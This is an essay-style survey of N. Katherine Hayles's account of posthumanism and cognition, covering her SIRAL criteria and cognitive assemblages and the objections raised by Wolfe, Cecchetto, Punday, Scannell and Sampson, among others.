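# N. Katherine Hayles: her influence on posthumanism and the criticisms of her account of cognition

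## Hayles's work and her definition of cognition

N. Katherine Hayles is a literary scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, who writes about literature, science and technology. Her 1999 book popularized the word "posthuman" in the humanities, and in later books she argues that bacteria, plants and some computers are cognitive. Posthumanism, broadly, questions the older view of the human being as an autonomous, rational individual and the measure of everything else. It differs from transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to surpass their biological limits. Critics say that Hayles's account of cognition is too broad, that it tends toward panpsychism (the view that mind or experience is a basic feature found throughout the physical world), and that she is imprecise about what computers do.

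Hayles trained as a chemist before she turned to literature. Her curriculum vitae lists a bachelor's degree in chemistry from the Rochester Institute of Technology (1966), work as a research chemist at Xerox and a master's degree in chemistry from the California Institute of Technology (1969), followed by a doctorate in English from the University of Rochester (1977). In *My First Book and Where It Led*, Hayles (2025) credits chemistry with her belief that scientific methods are the best route to reliable knowledge, and literary study with her conviction that culture shapes what everyone thinks, including scientists. The "science wars" of the 1990s, when scientists and cultural critics fought over whether science discovers its laws or constructs them, were painful for her. She settled the question for herself with a position she named constrained constructivism, which holds that culture shapes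 scientific models and that testing them against experience can show a model to be wrong but never prove it correct. She has brought laboratory results into humanities arguments ever since.

### How information lost its body

The roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that strips away a human brain layer by layer, reading the information in each layer and copying it into a computer. At the end the skull is empty, and the patient wakes up inside the machine with the same mind as before. In *How We Became Posthuman*, Hayles (1999) recalls that this dream struck her as a nightmare. She asks how someone so intelligent could believe that a mind would stay the same in an entirely different medium.

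Her answer is a history of cybernetics, the post-war science of communication and control, whose founders wanted one theory for animals, humans and machines. Its basic device is the feedback loop, in which a system's output returns to it as input and corrects what it does next, as when sweating cools an overheated body. Norbert Wiener, Claude Shannon, John von Neumann, Warren McCulloch and dozens of others developed the field at the Macy Conferences, a series of meetings in the 1940s and 1950s. They needed a theory of information, a model of neurons as information processors, and computers that ran on binary code. Shannon and Wiener defined information as something distinct from whatever carries it. Hayles argues that it was then a small step to picture information as a bodiless fluid that could pass between flesh and silicon without loss, and a person as a pattern that happens to occupy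 a brain.

"Posthuman" is her name for the view of the person that came out of this history. People who hold it rank informational pattern above material form, so that having a biological body looks like an accident. They regard consciousness as a minor latecomer in evolution, and the body as the first prosthesis a person learns to use, to which others can be added in the same spirit. Most important for Hayles, they conceive of the human being in a way that allows a seamless join with intelligent machines. Implants are not required. A biologically unaltered person counts as posthuman if she understands herself on this model, and Hayles reports catching herself saying that her "sleep agent" wanted to rest while her "food agent" wanted to go to the store. (The theorist Cary Wolfe later objected to how she used the term.)

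Hayles objects to separating information from its body, arguing that the particulars of thought depend on the body that does the thinking. She also argues that particular people chose this abstraction, since the British physicist Donald MacKay had proposed a fully embodied theory of information as an alternative to Shannon's. Her political argument is that liberal philosophers since the Enlightenment had identified the self with the rational mind, which owned a body without quite being one, and could present that self as universal only by ignoring bodies, including their sex and race. A posthuman made of pure pattern repeats the omission. Hayles does not want to restore the liberal self, but she fears a culture of people who treat their bodies as "fashion accessories rather than the ground of being." She hopes for a posthuman that welcomes information technology and still accepts that human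 life is finite and depends on a material world.

Hayles's later books moved from the body to cognition. By Hayles's own summary, *How We Think* (2012) argued that humans and their tools have evolved together, a process she calls technogenesis. In her account, cooking with fire changed the human jaw and mouth, which later helped language to emerge, and computational media now drive the same process much faster. *Unthought* (Hayles, 2017) examined mental processes that consciousness cannot reach and extended cognition to plants, single-celled organisms and technical systems. If a creature can be cognitive without being conscious, every living thing could have some cognitive ability, as *Bacteria to AI* (2025) claims. The book also claims that humans depend on other cognitive beings, living and artificial.

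### Thinking, cognition and choice

Hayles uses the word "thinking" only for high-level conscious operations such as abstract reasoning, mathematics and the use of language. She treats thinking as one kind of cognition, as she did in an early version of the account, *Cognition Everywhere* (Hayles, 2014).

On her account, most human cognition is nonconscious. We cannot observe it through introspection, but it interprets information and guides action. *Nonconscious Cognitions*, the opening chapter of *Unthought*, lists some of its functions: assembling bodily signals into a coherent sense of the body, recognising patterns too subtle for conscious notice, and drawing inferences that influence behaviour. Above all, it keeps consciousness, which is slow and has little capacity, from being overwhelmed. In *When We Became Posthuman*, an interview with Damiani (2025), she distinguishes it from Freud's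 unconscious, which consists of material that consciousness has repressed and therefore requires consciousness to exist first. Nonconscious cognition evolved before consciousness and communicates with it all the time.

In Hayles's account, consciousness also edits out what doesn't fit a coherent story. She cites a well-known experiment in which people count the passes in a basketball video and most fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking across the playing area. She thinks the same insistence on coherence leads humans to overrate their importance in the systems around them.

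In 2017, Hayles defined cognition as "a process that interprets information within contexts that connect it with meaning." The definition is meant to cover a good deal outside the human brain as well as within it. It does not mention consciousness and depends instead on "interprets" and "meaning", both of which she uses in a broad sense.

Hayles holds that interpreting means choosing, and that choice does not require free will. Daniel Punday, reviewing *Unthought* in *Algorithm, Thought, and the Humanities* (2018), quotes her description of choices as "programmatic decisions among alternative courses of action". A tree that moves its leaves to catch more sunlight chooses in this sense because it takes one of the courses available to it, even though the programme is in its genes.

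In *Unthought Meets The Assemblage Brain* (Hayles and Sampson, 2018), a dialogue with the media theorist Tony Sampson, Hayles takes from the philosopher John Dewey the idea that the meaning of an action lies in its consequences. For living things, the most basic consequences concern survival. A computer has no drive to survive, but people design it for purposes, and its selection of one command over another has consequences in the environment where it operates. Hayles counts that as meaning for the system. She draws here on biosemiotics, which studies living processes as the making and reading of signs. Biosemioticians follow the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in holding that a sign involves an interpretant, which Hayles glosses as the "someone" for whom it signifies. Shannon's concept of information does not include this "someone", and on this point Hayles's account of cognition continues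 her 1999 argument.

The definition divides the world into cognizers, which include humans, all other organisms and many technical systems, and noncognizers, which are material processes and inanimate objects. Her usual example of a noncognizer is a glacier, which cannot choose to slide into a shady valley rather than a sunny one. In the 2014 essay she wrote that anyone who knows the relevant forces can calculate the glacier's path precisely. She contrasted it with a termite mound, which emerges as termites follow simple rules about chemical trails, and which has an "intention toward" something, the protection of the colony. She conceded in the same essay that the line between material processes and complex systems may not always be clear. Cognizers differ from one another only in degree. Hayles (2018), in *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages*, describes a spectrum with plants near the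 bottom and humans, other primates and some other mammals near the top.

Cognizers also work together in cognitive assemblages, which are arrangements of humans and technical systems through which information, interpretations and decisions flow. Members join and leave as circumstances change. Hayles's example, as Punday reports it, is the military drone. A human pilot flies it, but the drone does much of its own processing, such as keeping itself level, and the assemblage also includes tactical commanders, lawyers and presidential staff. Because no single member makes the whole decision, Hayles asks whether the device, the people who set it in motion or the manufacturer should be held responsible when a drone acting autonomously uses lethal force.

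### The five criteria of 2025

In May 2025 she tightened the account. Hayles, in *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)*, first divides human cognition more finely than before. Thinking sits at the top of a pyramid. Beneath it is implicit cognition, which runs learned motor skills such as cycling, and nonconscious cognition, the fast recogniser of patterns, forms the base. (In her retrospective of the same year she treats "implicit" and "nonconscious" as two names for one thing.)

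She bases the upper boundary on an experiment by Scott Albert, John Krakauer and colleagues, who asked people to steer a cursor towards a dot with a joystick after rotating the cursor's movement relative to the joystick's by 20, 40 or 60 degrees. Implicit learning levelled off at the same point whatever the rotation, while deliberate learning took longer as the rotation grew. The more people learned deliberately, the longer implicit learning took to settle. The researchers concluded that deliberate learning reduces the error signal that implicit learning needs, and Hayles takes the result as proof of two distinct learning systems.

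She then sets out five criteria that an organism's behaviour must meet to count as cognitive, under the acronym SIRAL:

- Sensing: the organism receives information from its environment.
- Interpreting: it processes that information by selecting among options, which means that it can get things wrong.
- Responding flexibly: it has more than one response available. Tree-frog embryos, for instance, can hatch ahead of schedule when a snake attacks the eggs.
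- Anticipating: it prepares for something that has not yet happened, as a dog does when it waits at the door for a child to come home from school.
- Learning: it changes its behaviour as a result of earlier experience.

Hayles also uses the list to exclude inflexible adaptations, meaning automatic responses fixed by evolution, and simple homeostatic devices, which only hold a condition steady through an automatic feedback cycle, as a household thermostat does. Her own example of something that doesn't qualify comes from an 1853 experiment in which the physiologist Eduard Pflüger removed the brains of frogs and put acid-soaked paper on their bellies. Each frog's leg still moved to wipe the acid away, and if Pflüger cut off that leg, the other one made the same motion. Hayles grants that the frogs sensed the acid and even that their remaining nerves interpreted it, but she finds no flexibility,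 anticipation or learning, and so no cognition. She adds that this does not make brains necessary for cognition in general, because a frog's cognition evolved to work through a brain, while an organism that evolved without one may manage by other means.

Hayles writes that there is no "right" set of criteria, and that any set should be judged by how useful it is, above all for distinguishing cognition from adaptation. She also warns that biologists may find flexibility in behaviour they have long considered a fixed adaptation, as they did with the tree frogs' hatching.

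An organism that meets all five criteria forms a model of its world, generalising from past encounters to predict the next one. Hayles links this to the umwelt, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a given species can sense and act on it. An insect that sees ultraviolet light and a moth that navigates by magnetic fields live in different umwelten, and humans can study both without experiencing either. Hayles extends the term to computers. In her view, large language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge bodies of text to predict and produce language, have an umwelt made of human writing and no access to their physical surroundings. She argues that they too are cognitive by a modified version of the criteria.

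### Why she wants a broad concept

Hayles openly wants the concept to serve an ethical purpose. She told Damiani that the belief that human cognition is superior to every other kind has been a driving force in the present ecological crises, because it persuaded people that they had the right to dominate other species and use up the planet's resources. If cognition is found throughout the living world, humans lose their best argument for being exceptional. Catherine Bowden, who reviewed *Bacteria to AI* for the British Society for Literature and Science, describes how Hayles applies this idea to gene editing. CRISPR uses a defence that bacteria evolved against viruses, in which they copy a piece of a virus's DNA and later use it to recognise and attack that virus. Hayles therefore treats gene editing as a joint achievement of human and bacterial cognition.

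Hayles's other aim is a vocabulary that fits both organisms and computers. In *Can Computers Create Meanings?*, Hayles (2019) complains that many philosophers, and even some computer scientists, regard computers as mere calculators. She thinks this distorts any account of societies in which people and machines interpret information together. She also disagrees with Terrence Deacon, an ally in biosemiotics whose theory of how signs emerged from living processes she otherwise admires, because he denies that computers are cognitive. Hayles replies that he and others assume a being must be autonomous to be cognitive, an assumption she calls "biologism". She agrees that computers are clearly not autonomous, but argues that they evolve through their partnership with humans, and that design and purpose do for them what survival and reproduction do for organisms.

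Hayles uses the same terms for organisms and computers without claiming that they share a mechanism. In *Nonconscious Cognitions* she claims only that nonconscious cognition performs similar functions in both, in very different material settings that remain crucial to how each works. She doubts that conscious thought generally consists of manipulating formal symbols. She told Sampson that she rejects this picture of the brain because it lacks evidence and leaves out what a brain has to work with, including the skin, the viscera and the rest of the nervous system.

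## The published record of her influence on posthumanism, media theory and the digital humanities

Hayles popularized an existing word, "posthuman". David Cecchetto (2013), in *N. Katherine Hayles and Humanist Technological Posthumanism*, judges that the term gained currency in the humanities, especially in North America, only with her 1999 book. He calls her "perhaps the catalyzing figure" of posthumanist writing about technology, and thinks this holds even for scholars who argue against her. He finds it ironic that Hayles presented the book as an intervention in an existing discourse, since that discourse hardly had a name until she told its history as a single story.

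Later surveys of the field still give her a prominent place. Stefan Herbrechter's *(Un)Learning to Be Human?* (2024) lists her book with Donna Haraway's "Cyborg Manifesto" (1985) and Cary Wolfe's *Critical Environments* (1998) among the works that prepared the ground for posthumanism as a critique of humanism. Lígia Bernardino, Marinela Freitas and Ricardo Gil Soeiro put her first among the six authors in their Portuguese anthology, *Pós-humano. Que futuro?* (2020). Joseph Tabbi's *Interlude* (2024) devotes a chapter to Hayles and the "cognitive turn" in literary posthumanism.

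Inclusion in an anthology shows that people read and teach Hayles, but not that she is right, since scholars also reprint and cite work they think is mistaken. It also doesn't show what they took from her. Some apply her ideas, some cite her book as a landmark, and others argue against her position. Her best-known readers have done all three, sometimes on the same page.

Haraway accepted Hayles's argument but gave up the word "posthuman". Neil Badmington's *Man Saved by Wolfe* (2010) quotes a 2006 interview in which she praised Hayles's "smart, wonderful book" and allied herself with its attention to "the materialities of information", the physical forms that information always takes. By then she had stopped using "posthuman" because enthusiasts for technological enhancement could so easily take it over. In *When Species Meet* (2008) she wrote, "I am not a posthumanist". She now preferred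 to write about companion species, the creatures alongside which humans become what they are.

### Wolfe's objection

Wolfe, a professor of English at Rice University, kept a version of the word but defined it against Hayles. In a passage of his book *What Is Posthumanism?* that Badmington quotes, he writes that the "net effect" of her book is to link the posthuman with "a kind of triumphant disembodiment". He says that Hayles's usage sets embodiment and the posthuman against each other, and that his own does the opposite. In a short essay introducing the book, also titled *What Is Posthumanism?*, Wolfe (2010) therefore calls his position posthumanist rather than posthuman. He wants to get past humanism but not the body. He regards transhumanists as a familiar kind of humanist who still believes in human perfectibility, rationality and autonomy and dreams of escaping their animal origins.

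Wolfe's sources differ from Hayles's. He draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's systems theory, which describes societies and minds as systems that produce themselves through their own operations. He also draws on deconstruction, including the philosopher Jacques Derrida's argument that meaning depends on a play of marks that no speaker's intention controls. Wolfe thinks that each theory needs the other, and that together they explain how meaning can arise without a conscious human being as its source and guarantor. Hayles later reached a similar conclusion through biosemiotics.

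The pairing also gives Wolfe a stricter test of what counts as posthumanist. For him, posthumanism has to change how people think as well as what they think about, so a critic can write about animals or cyborgs and remain a humanist in method. An animal-rights philosopher who values animals for how closely they resemble a normal human being, for example, extends moral concern to more beings but still judges them by a human standard.

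Hayles's text supports only part of Wolfe's charge. Her list of posthuman assumptions does include the view that the biological body is an accident, but she attacks these assumptions, which she attributes to cyberneticians and their heirs. In *Posthuman Pleasures*, a review of the 1999 book, Dennis Weiss takes her real subject to be the contest over which kind of posthuman people will become. Wolfe concedes, in the same passage as the charge, that Hayles "rightly criticizes" the fantasies of disembodiment and autonomy that he opposes.

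Wolfe and Hayles agree on the body. His remaining complaint is about the word "posthuman," which Hayles used both for the view she feared and for the one she hoped would replace it. He has a point, and Haraway's reason for dropping the term supports him. Hayles had seen the danger too. Badmington notes that Hayles admits, on the last page of her conclusion, that her stories have at times seemed to present the posthuman as something to fear.

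She has since also rejected the view that the book urges readers to embrace the posthuman, calling it "a misunderstanding of that book" in a conversation with the philosopher Andrea Hiott on Love & Philosophy's *Rethinking Cognition*. She says she regarded the title as ironic, since claiming that everyone had already become posthuman would be a gross simplification. Some readers took the title literally, including the education scholars Nathan Snaza and John Weaver, who in *Introduction* attribute that claim to her and contrast her with Wolfe.

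The reply corrects readers who took the book as an endorsement. It does not answer Wolfe, who knew that Hayles disliked disembodiment but objected to what her usage suggests. The irony is also hard to find in the text, since Weiss quotes her statement there that "posthumanity is already here". Herbrechter (2026), in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, explains the past tense more convincingly by saying that Hayles chose it partly to show that the wish to overcome the human was already present when cybernetics began.

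### Cecchetto's objection

Cecchetto's criticism goes deeper, because Hayles could not answer it by changing her vocabulary. He argues that when she turns to ethics, she restores the humanism she opposes. In his view, she wants an ethically defensible posthumanism but never explains what its ethics consists in. She holds that machines count as agents, but he finds no account of what they are responsible to. He concludes that she still judges posthumanism from the standpoint of an individual human being, without questioning that standpoint.

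Cecchetto's main evidence is Hayles's use of "meaning". In *My Mother Was a Computer* (2005), she defines materiality as constructions of matter "that matter for human meaning", which makes humans the standard for what counts as material. Cecchetto asked her about this after a public lecture. She agreed that meaning has a privileged place in her thought and suggested that one might define humans as animals that seek meaning. But she said she wanted to end the assumption that only consciousness can make meaning.

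Cecchetto then uses an argument of Wolfe's against Hayles. Wolfe had written that liberals extend moral consideration to one excluded group after another without changing the picture of the human being who extends it. Hayles adds machines to the list of agents, and Cecchetto thinks she does so in the same liberal spirit.

Cecchetto published this four years before *Unthought*, where Hayles ties meaning to consequences for any organism or technical system. That answers much of his complaint about meaning, but not his point about ethics. In the Love & Philosophy conversation, she suggests that one could see human history as the ability to enlarge "the circles of care", which is very nearly the pattern Wolfe described. She also argues there that anthropomorphism is inevitable, because people think with human brains, but that anthropocentrism, the belief that humans are superior and therefore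 entitled to dominate, is not. This defence seems reasonable, and Cecchetto himself allows that her human baseline is "not a bad thing". But she still concedes his main point, because a human being continues to decide who deserves care.

### Braidotti and the new materialists

The philosopher Rosi Braidotti is often named alongside Hayles, but there is little sign that she built on Hayles's work. In *The Posthuman*, Braidotti (2013) divides posthuman thought into three strands. Martha Nussbaum represents a "reactive" strand, which answers globalisation by reasserting humanist values. Scholars of science and technology pursue an "analytic" strand, which Braidotti finds useful but politically neutral. Her own "critical" strand descends from the French poststructuralists, from feminists who rejected universal claims about "Man", and from the anti-colonial writers Frantz Fanon and Aimé Césaire.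 She also credits Edward Said, Paul Gilroy and the ecofeminists Maria Mies and Vandana Shiva. Hayles does not appear in this genealogy. In lecture slides, Braidotti (2021) lists the 1999 book as one of twelve entries under the feminist, queer and trans posthuman, which acknowledges Hayles as a predecessor but does not adopt any of her concepts.

Braidotti and Hayles both reject the liberal idea of the self-sufficient individual and insist that thinking beings have bodies and live in particular places. In 2013 Braidotti was already describing autonomous machines, including military drones, as part of an "assemblage" of human and nonhuman actors, four years before Hayles published her account of cognitive assemblages. The term was common among readers of the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, so this doesn't show that either borrowed from the other.

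Hayles and Braidotti disagree about matter. Braidotti holds that all matter, including the human body, is "intelligent and self-organizing". In *A Theoretical Framework for the Critical Posthumanities* (2019) she proposes to build a new group of disciplines on this idea. She bases the idea on a "neo-Spinozist" monism, named after the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who held that there is only one substance. From this monism she derives a continuum between mind and body and another between nature and culture. Hayles does not go so far, since she counts rocks and glaciers as noncognizers.

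Braidotti and Hayles also disagree about the self. Braidotti wants a new theory of the subject because she thinks values, social belonging and political accountability all require one. Hayles has organised her later work around cognition. In the Love & Philosophy conversation she reserves selfhood for conscious beings, which leaves most of her cognizers without a self.

Herbrechter classes Braidotti as a feminist new materialist, and Hayles as one only "to some extent". New materialists attribute agency and force to matter itself, often drawing on Deleuze. Hayles devotes a chapter of *Unthought* to them. She agrees in part with Braidotti, Elizabeth Grosz and the media theorist Jussi Parikka, but objects that new materialists leave out consciousness and are vague about "force".

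Punday, in *Algorithm, Thought, and the Humanities*, reports the second complaint in detail. Hayles quotes a passage by Grosz and objects that it fails to distinguish between kinds of force, although scientists have studied the differences at length. Since Grosz wrote the passage, the objection applies to Braidotti only to the extent that she relies on the same idea. Punday regrets that Hayles criticises Deleuze through his followers, because this leaves it unclear whether his theory is imprecise or they apply it badly. He adds that "force" may serve different purposes in physics and philosophy. That is a fair defence of a philosopher who claims nothing about physics, but it works less well for Braidotti, who cites scientific advances as a reason to think the boundary between nature and culture has blurred.

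### Media-specific analysis and three kinds of reading

In media theory, Hayles argued that her fellow literary critics took print for granted and unknowingly applied its assumptions to works in other media. She proposed media-specific analysis, in which critics ask how a work's medium shapes it. One of her examples is Shelley Jackson's *Patchwork Girl*, a story in electronic hypertext. Hayles argues that the story breaks up the unified subject and reassembles it as a multiplicity, because the work of coding and decoding passes between writer, computer and user.

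On the same principle, Hayles regards turning a printed book into an electronic text as a kind of translation, and asks critics to specify what it gains and loses. Cecchetto asks from whose point of view these gains and losses are judged, and takes the question as further proof that her theory centres on a human reader without acknowledging it. This objection seems minor for literary criticism, which people write for other people.

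In *How We Think* (2012), Hayles distinguished three kinds of reading. Close reading is slow attention to the wording of a text, and literature departments have long treated it as their defining skill. Hyper reading is what people do online when they skim, filter by keyword, follow links and pick out fragments. In machine reading, a program searches a body of text for patterns. Hayles proposed that machine reading could be a first pass that finds patterns for human readers to interpret. She wanted to keep close reading and have students learn when each kind is useful.

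Her reason was technogenesis, the joint evolution of humans and their tools, which she describes today as a feedback loop. Computers speed up people's responses, people come to expect the new pace, and designers build faster systems for them. Small habits such as clicking a mouse may also retrain the brain's circuits. In the Love & Philosophy conversation she adds that infants are born with more synapses than they will ever have again and prune them to suit their surroundings, so children in very different environments develop different brains. These changes happen within a lifetime, so "evolve" has a looser meaning here than in her account of how cooking altered the human jaw. The difference matters to her disagreement with Nicholas Carr, who argues that digital media make people stupider by shortening their attention. Hayles answers that hyper reading is an adaptation, but an adaptation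 within one lifetime may still have drawbacks for the reader.

R. Joshua Scannell, in *How We Think About Technology (Without Thinking About Politics)*, accepts much of this. He finds the theory of technogenesis clear and useful, though not especially new (many readers associate the term with the philosopher Bernard Stiegler), but he thinks it lacks political economy. Students may skim because computers have changed their brains, he writes, but they may just as plausibly skim because they have full-time jobs and heavy debts. He is scathing about her proposals that the humanities let unpaid hobbyists gather research data and form partnerships with companies such as Google. He points out that she speaks only to administrators in the chapter where she makes these proposals.

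Hayles acknowledges in the book that the interests of large corporations can conflict with those of individuals, so Scannell overstates his case if he means she never noticed this conflict. His complaint about labour is harder to answer. He offers no evidence that debt explains hyper reading better than technogenesis does, but he needs only to show that she ignored a serious rival explanation.

Scannell also discusses her dispute with Lev Manovich, a media theorist who had called narrative and database "natural enemies" and expected the database to win. Hayles replied that they depend on each other like organisms in symbiosis, because a database needs narrative as soon as anyone asks what its contents mean. Scannell sides with Hayles on this point but objects to her further claim that databases are spatial and cannot represent time as richly as stories do. He says this may describe how programmers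 arrange data, but it doesn't follow that it is true of the database as a cultural form. He notes that data analysts make their money by finding patterns across time, often in databases that do not work together.

### The 2019 special issue

In 2019 the journal *Theory, Culture & Society* published a special issue on Hayles's work. Its editor, Louise Amoore, explains in *Thinking with Algorithms* that the contributors first presented their papers at a workshop with Hayles at Durham University in 2015. The issue ends with an interview in which Hayles responds to some of the contributors' questions.

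Amoore's own introduction clearly adopts Hayles's approach. It begins with a 2016 Google project in which researchers trained a neural network on the works of 1,000 dead authors to predict what each was likely to write next. Amoore suggests that a "Haylesian" reader would be wary of the idea that machines are displacing deep human reading, and would examine how machines and human reading change each other. She doubts that Hayles would welcome the adjective but thinks she has earned it, given how readily scholars say "Latourian" after the sociologist Bruno Latour.

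She also finds an ethics in Hayles's work, although Hayles says in the interview that she is not an ethicist. Hayles argues that an effective intervention has to be part of a system's operation, so critics must learn how the system works and look for "inflection points" where a change would alter what the whole assemblage does. This partly answers Cecchetto, although it leaves open what people should aim for when they intervene.

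Hayles influenced the other contributors to varying degrees. Celia Lury and Sophie Day study recommendation algorithms, which place a person in shifting groups according to chains of "likes", and Amoore connects this with Hayles's account of a self without a firm boundary. Donald MacKenzie writes about high-frequency trading, in which algorithms buy and sell faster than any human can follow. Hayles had written about the "temporal gap" this creates between human and technical cognition. But MacKenzie takes his central concept, the "interaction order", from the sociologist Erving Goffman, and Amoore, rather than MacKenzie, draws the link to Hayles in the introduction. Michael Dieter contributes a study of user-experience design, and Luciana Parisi an article on machine reasoning.

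Invited papers from a workshop with Hayles are good evidence that specialists found her work worth arguing with, but they provide little evidence of how far it has spread. Amoore complains of "a form of neglect", saying that scholars preoccupied with the "digital" have overlooked Hayles in some work in digital geography, software studies and the sociology of data.

### Punday on science as fact and as interpretation

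Punday criticizes how Hayles uses science. In *Unthought*, she discusses a debate between the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John McDowell over how far reason pervades human experience, including "absorbed coping", such as walking through a door without attending to the action of opening it. Hayles finds it remarkable that neither cites any experiments, and faults both for missing the difference between conscious and nonconscious processing. Punday replies that philosophers work by criticism and thought experiment, and that a finding changes when it moves from one discipline to another. He thinks Hayles too often treats scientific results as facts that humanists need only collect.

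Hayles defends the digital humanities against critics who complain that algorithms can only describe, leaving the interesting work of interpretation undone. She answers that every description depends on a theory about which details matter. She also argues that "dumb" results can prompt good questions. For example, a count of definite articles in the titles of gothic fiction can lead a researcher to ask about the place names in them. Punday likes this argument but cannot reconcile it with her wish to settle disputes by experiment. He is also disappointed by her promise that the humanities can contribute to architecture, engineering and industrial design, because all the examples in her concluding chapter are digital projects on literary texts.

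Her constrained constructivism could reconcile the two attitudes. On that view, experiments can rule out a philosophical claim and still leave several others possible. That would justify asking Dreyfus and McDowell to read some neuroscience, but not expecting neuroscience to settle their argument. Punday's criticism holds where Hayles writes as if it could.

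## Is the definition too broad? Conceptual arguments and experiments on organisms

For Hayles, to interpret is to select among options, even if a programme fully determines the selection. Many things select in this sense. The valve in a toilet cistern lets water in or shuts it off according to the position of a float, but few people would say that it interprets the water level. If "interpret" and "choose" mean no more than this, Hayles counts bacteria and plants as cognitive only by widening the word "cognition" to cover any control device.

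In *Ei-tietoinen kognitio monitieteisenä käsitteenä* (2021), a largely favourable Finnish review of *Unthought*, Kaisa Kortekallio calls the concept very broad and complains that Hayles never analyses how life and cognition are related. Kortekallio therefore can't tell how close Hayles is to the philosopher Evan Thompson, who holds that life is mind and mind is life, or whether technical systems would then count as living too.

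Philosophers have argued for a narrower definition of cognition, though not in response to Hayles. Fred Adams and Rebecca Garrison, in *The Mark of the Cognitive* (2013), tie cognition to acting for reasons. A person walks to the fridge because she believes there is food in it. A bacterium swims towards sugar because bacteria that did so left more descendants, but that isn't a reason the bacterium itself has. In *Cognition Wars* (2018), Adams argued, against biologists and other philosophers, that neither plants nor bacteria are cognitive.

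Hayles could answer that Adams is describing what she calls thinking, a word she already reserves for conscious beings. She also partly meets his objection by requiring that an interpretation be able to go wrong. Her example is a bacterium that moves towards what should be food and meets a toxin. Philosophers often similarly require that a mental state be able to misrepresent the world. But a thermostat can also get a room's temperature wrong, since a hot lamp beside it can make it turn off the heating when the room is cold.

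### A glacier, a thermostat and a bacterium

The glacier does not count as cognitive under any version of Hayles's account. It has no sensors and no alternatives, and nothing it could do would count as a mistake. She writes in the 2019 essay that where only one outcome is possible, there is a simple causal chain and no need to speak of interpretation.

The thermostat is a more awkward case because it falls somewhere between a hammer and a trading algorithm, which Hayles contrasted in 2014. People design both with an intention in mind, but on her account only the algorithm is cognitive. Unlike a hammer, it can pick among several strategies. In her 2018 dialogue with Tony Sampson, she singled out the "if/else" command, by which a computer does one thing if certain conditions hold and something else if they don't. She said such decisions "constitute an anticipation of what the consequences will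 be" and so make meaning for the system. A basic digital thermostat needs little more than one such command (if the room is colder than the set temperature, switch the boiler on, else switch it off), so on the 2018 account it makes meaning. Hayles might object that an older thermostat, with a metal strip that bends as it warms, isn't a computer, but it has the same consequences as the digital one, and she says meaning consists in consequences.

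Hayles's five criteria of 2025 (SIRAL) exclude the ordinary thermostat, which doesn't anticipate anything or change its behaviour, but not its successors. Nest's Learning Thermostat, on sale since 2011, records when people turn the heating up or down and starts to warm the house before they usually want it warm. It meets all five criteria, since it senses, selects, varies its response, anticipates and learns. Hayles may not object to including it, since she already extends the criteria to language models.

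*E. coli* qualifies easily under the 2017 definition. The bacterium swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a new direction. It compares the concentration of a chemical now with the concentration a few seconds ago, and tumbles less often when things are improving. Hayles follows the biologists Chris Fields and Michael Levin, who argue that a cell needs an internal frame of reference to make such comparisons. Maintaining the frame costs energy, so they infer that organisms detect only differences they can act on, and that these differences are therefore meaningful to them. (Hayles thinks this holds only for simple organisms. Cats and, in her experience, cows take an interest in things that are of no immediate use to them.)

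The bacterium meets the five criteria less clearly. It senses, selects and can err, and it has a memory of sorts. But it compares chemical concentrations in the same way however many gradients it has climbed, so it is difficult to call the process learning. On a strict reading, the Nest thermostat has a better claim to cognition than a swimming *E. coli*, which is awkward for anyone who holds that every living thing is cognitive.

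Deacon avoids the problem by restricting cognition to living things. So does his fellow biosemiotician Wendy Wheeler, who argues that no machine chooses its inputs or has a feeling body. Hayles calls these limits arbitrary. She says that machines with sensors do choose among inputs, and she sees no reason why a cognitive being must feel, grow or reproduce. She may be right, but without life as the test, she needs another way to exclude the simple thermostat. She replaces survival with design and purpose, which a thermostat has as much as a laptop does.

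### Sampson's objections

Sampson agrees with Hayles that the brain is not a computer manipulating symbols. He suspects, though, that she has only replaced symbols with signs and still pictures the brain as processing information. He asks where in the brain the signs arise, and whether any scan has shown this. He prefers the metaphor of the ocean, with its waves and rhythms, which he takes from Maxwell Bennett and Peter Hacker.

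Hayles replies that biosemioticians don't impose signs on biology from outside. Proteins on a cell's membrane fold in ways that let them detect foreign bacteria, and the detection is a sign to the cell that the invader isn't part of itself. Signs in this sense arise at every level from the cell upwards, so she doesn't expect to find them in one place. She uses "information" to mean what the anthropologist Gregory Bateson called a "difference that makes a difference". She sees some promise in the ocean but finds the biosemiotic approach far better developed.

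This deals with the question about location but is less effective against the complaint about metaphor, because an immunologist can describe the same proteins without mentioning signs. The word "sign" adds the point that the detection matters to the cell's survival. That point is worth making about a cell, but it doesn't apply to a computer, which has no survival at stake.

Sampson also finds the parallels between brains and information machines weak. Computers can read signs of emotion, he says, but they feel nothing. Hayles agrees, and says she is proposing a homology, which is more constrained than an analogy. She compares the forelimbs of a human, a lion and a whale, which differ in shape but, she says, have similar functions.

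Biologists use these terms the other way round. The three forelimbs are homologous because all three animals inherited them from a common ancestor, even though one grasps, one runs and one swims. Similar function without shared descent, as in the wings of birds and insects, is analogy. Hayles describes a likeness of function between brains and computers, so by the standard usage she is defending the analogy that Sampson attacked. The comparison can still have value, since bird and insect wings are both wings despite their different origins, but she can't give it extra authority by calling it a "homology".

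Sampson also complains that Hayles leaves too much out. He thinks of assemblages in terms of what bodies can do to one another, so he includes the things she calls noncognizers. His example is a storm that changes direction because human technology has warmed the sea. He is willing to call this a kind of deciding, though not an intentional one.

Hayles answers that rocks do not make choices or interpret anything. We can explain what a nonliving thing does as the result of all the forces acting on it, and engineers can simulate even cases that are too unstable to predict. She argues that if we treat storms and organisms alike as bodies exerting force, we lose sight of how flexibly organisms respond. She admits that the boundary is "permeable and fluctuating" but wants to reserve cognition for living things and computational media. Sampson was not persuaded. In a later chapter, *Nonconscious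 Affect*, he treats her as the most notable critic of new materialism from the cognitive side and sketches an alternative account of the nonconscious, drawn from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead.

### Panpsychism

The word "panpsychic" has been applied to Hayles's views approvingly. The introduction to Deena Larsen's (2026) review of *Bacteria to AI* in *electronic book review* refers to Larsen in the third person and praises her for "diving deep into the panpsychic realities of Hayles's views on cognition". Larsen's own text, which is about bacteria, trees, bees and AI, doesn't use the word. Sampson also mentions panpsychism in the dialogue, but only to say that he and Hayles needn't go into it.

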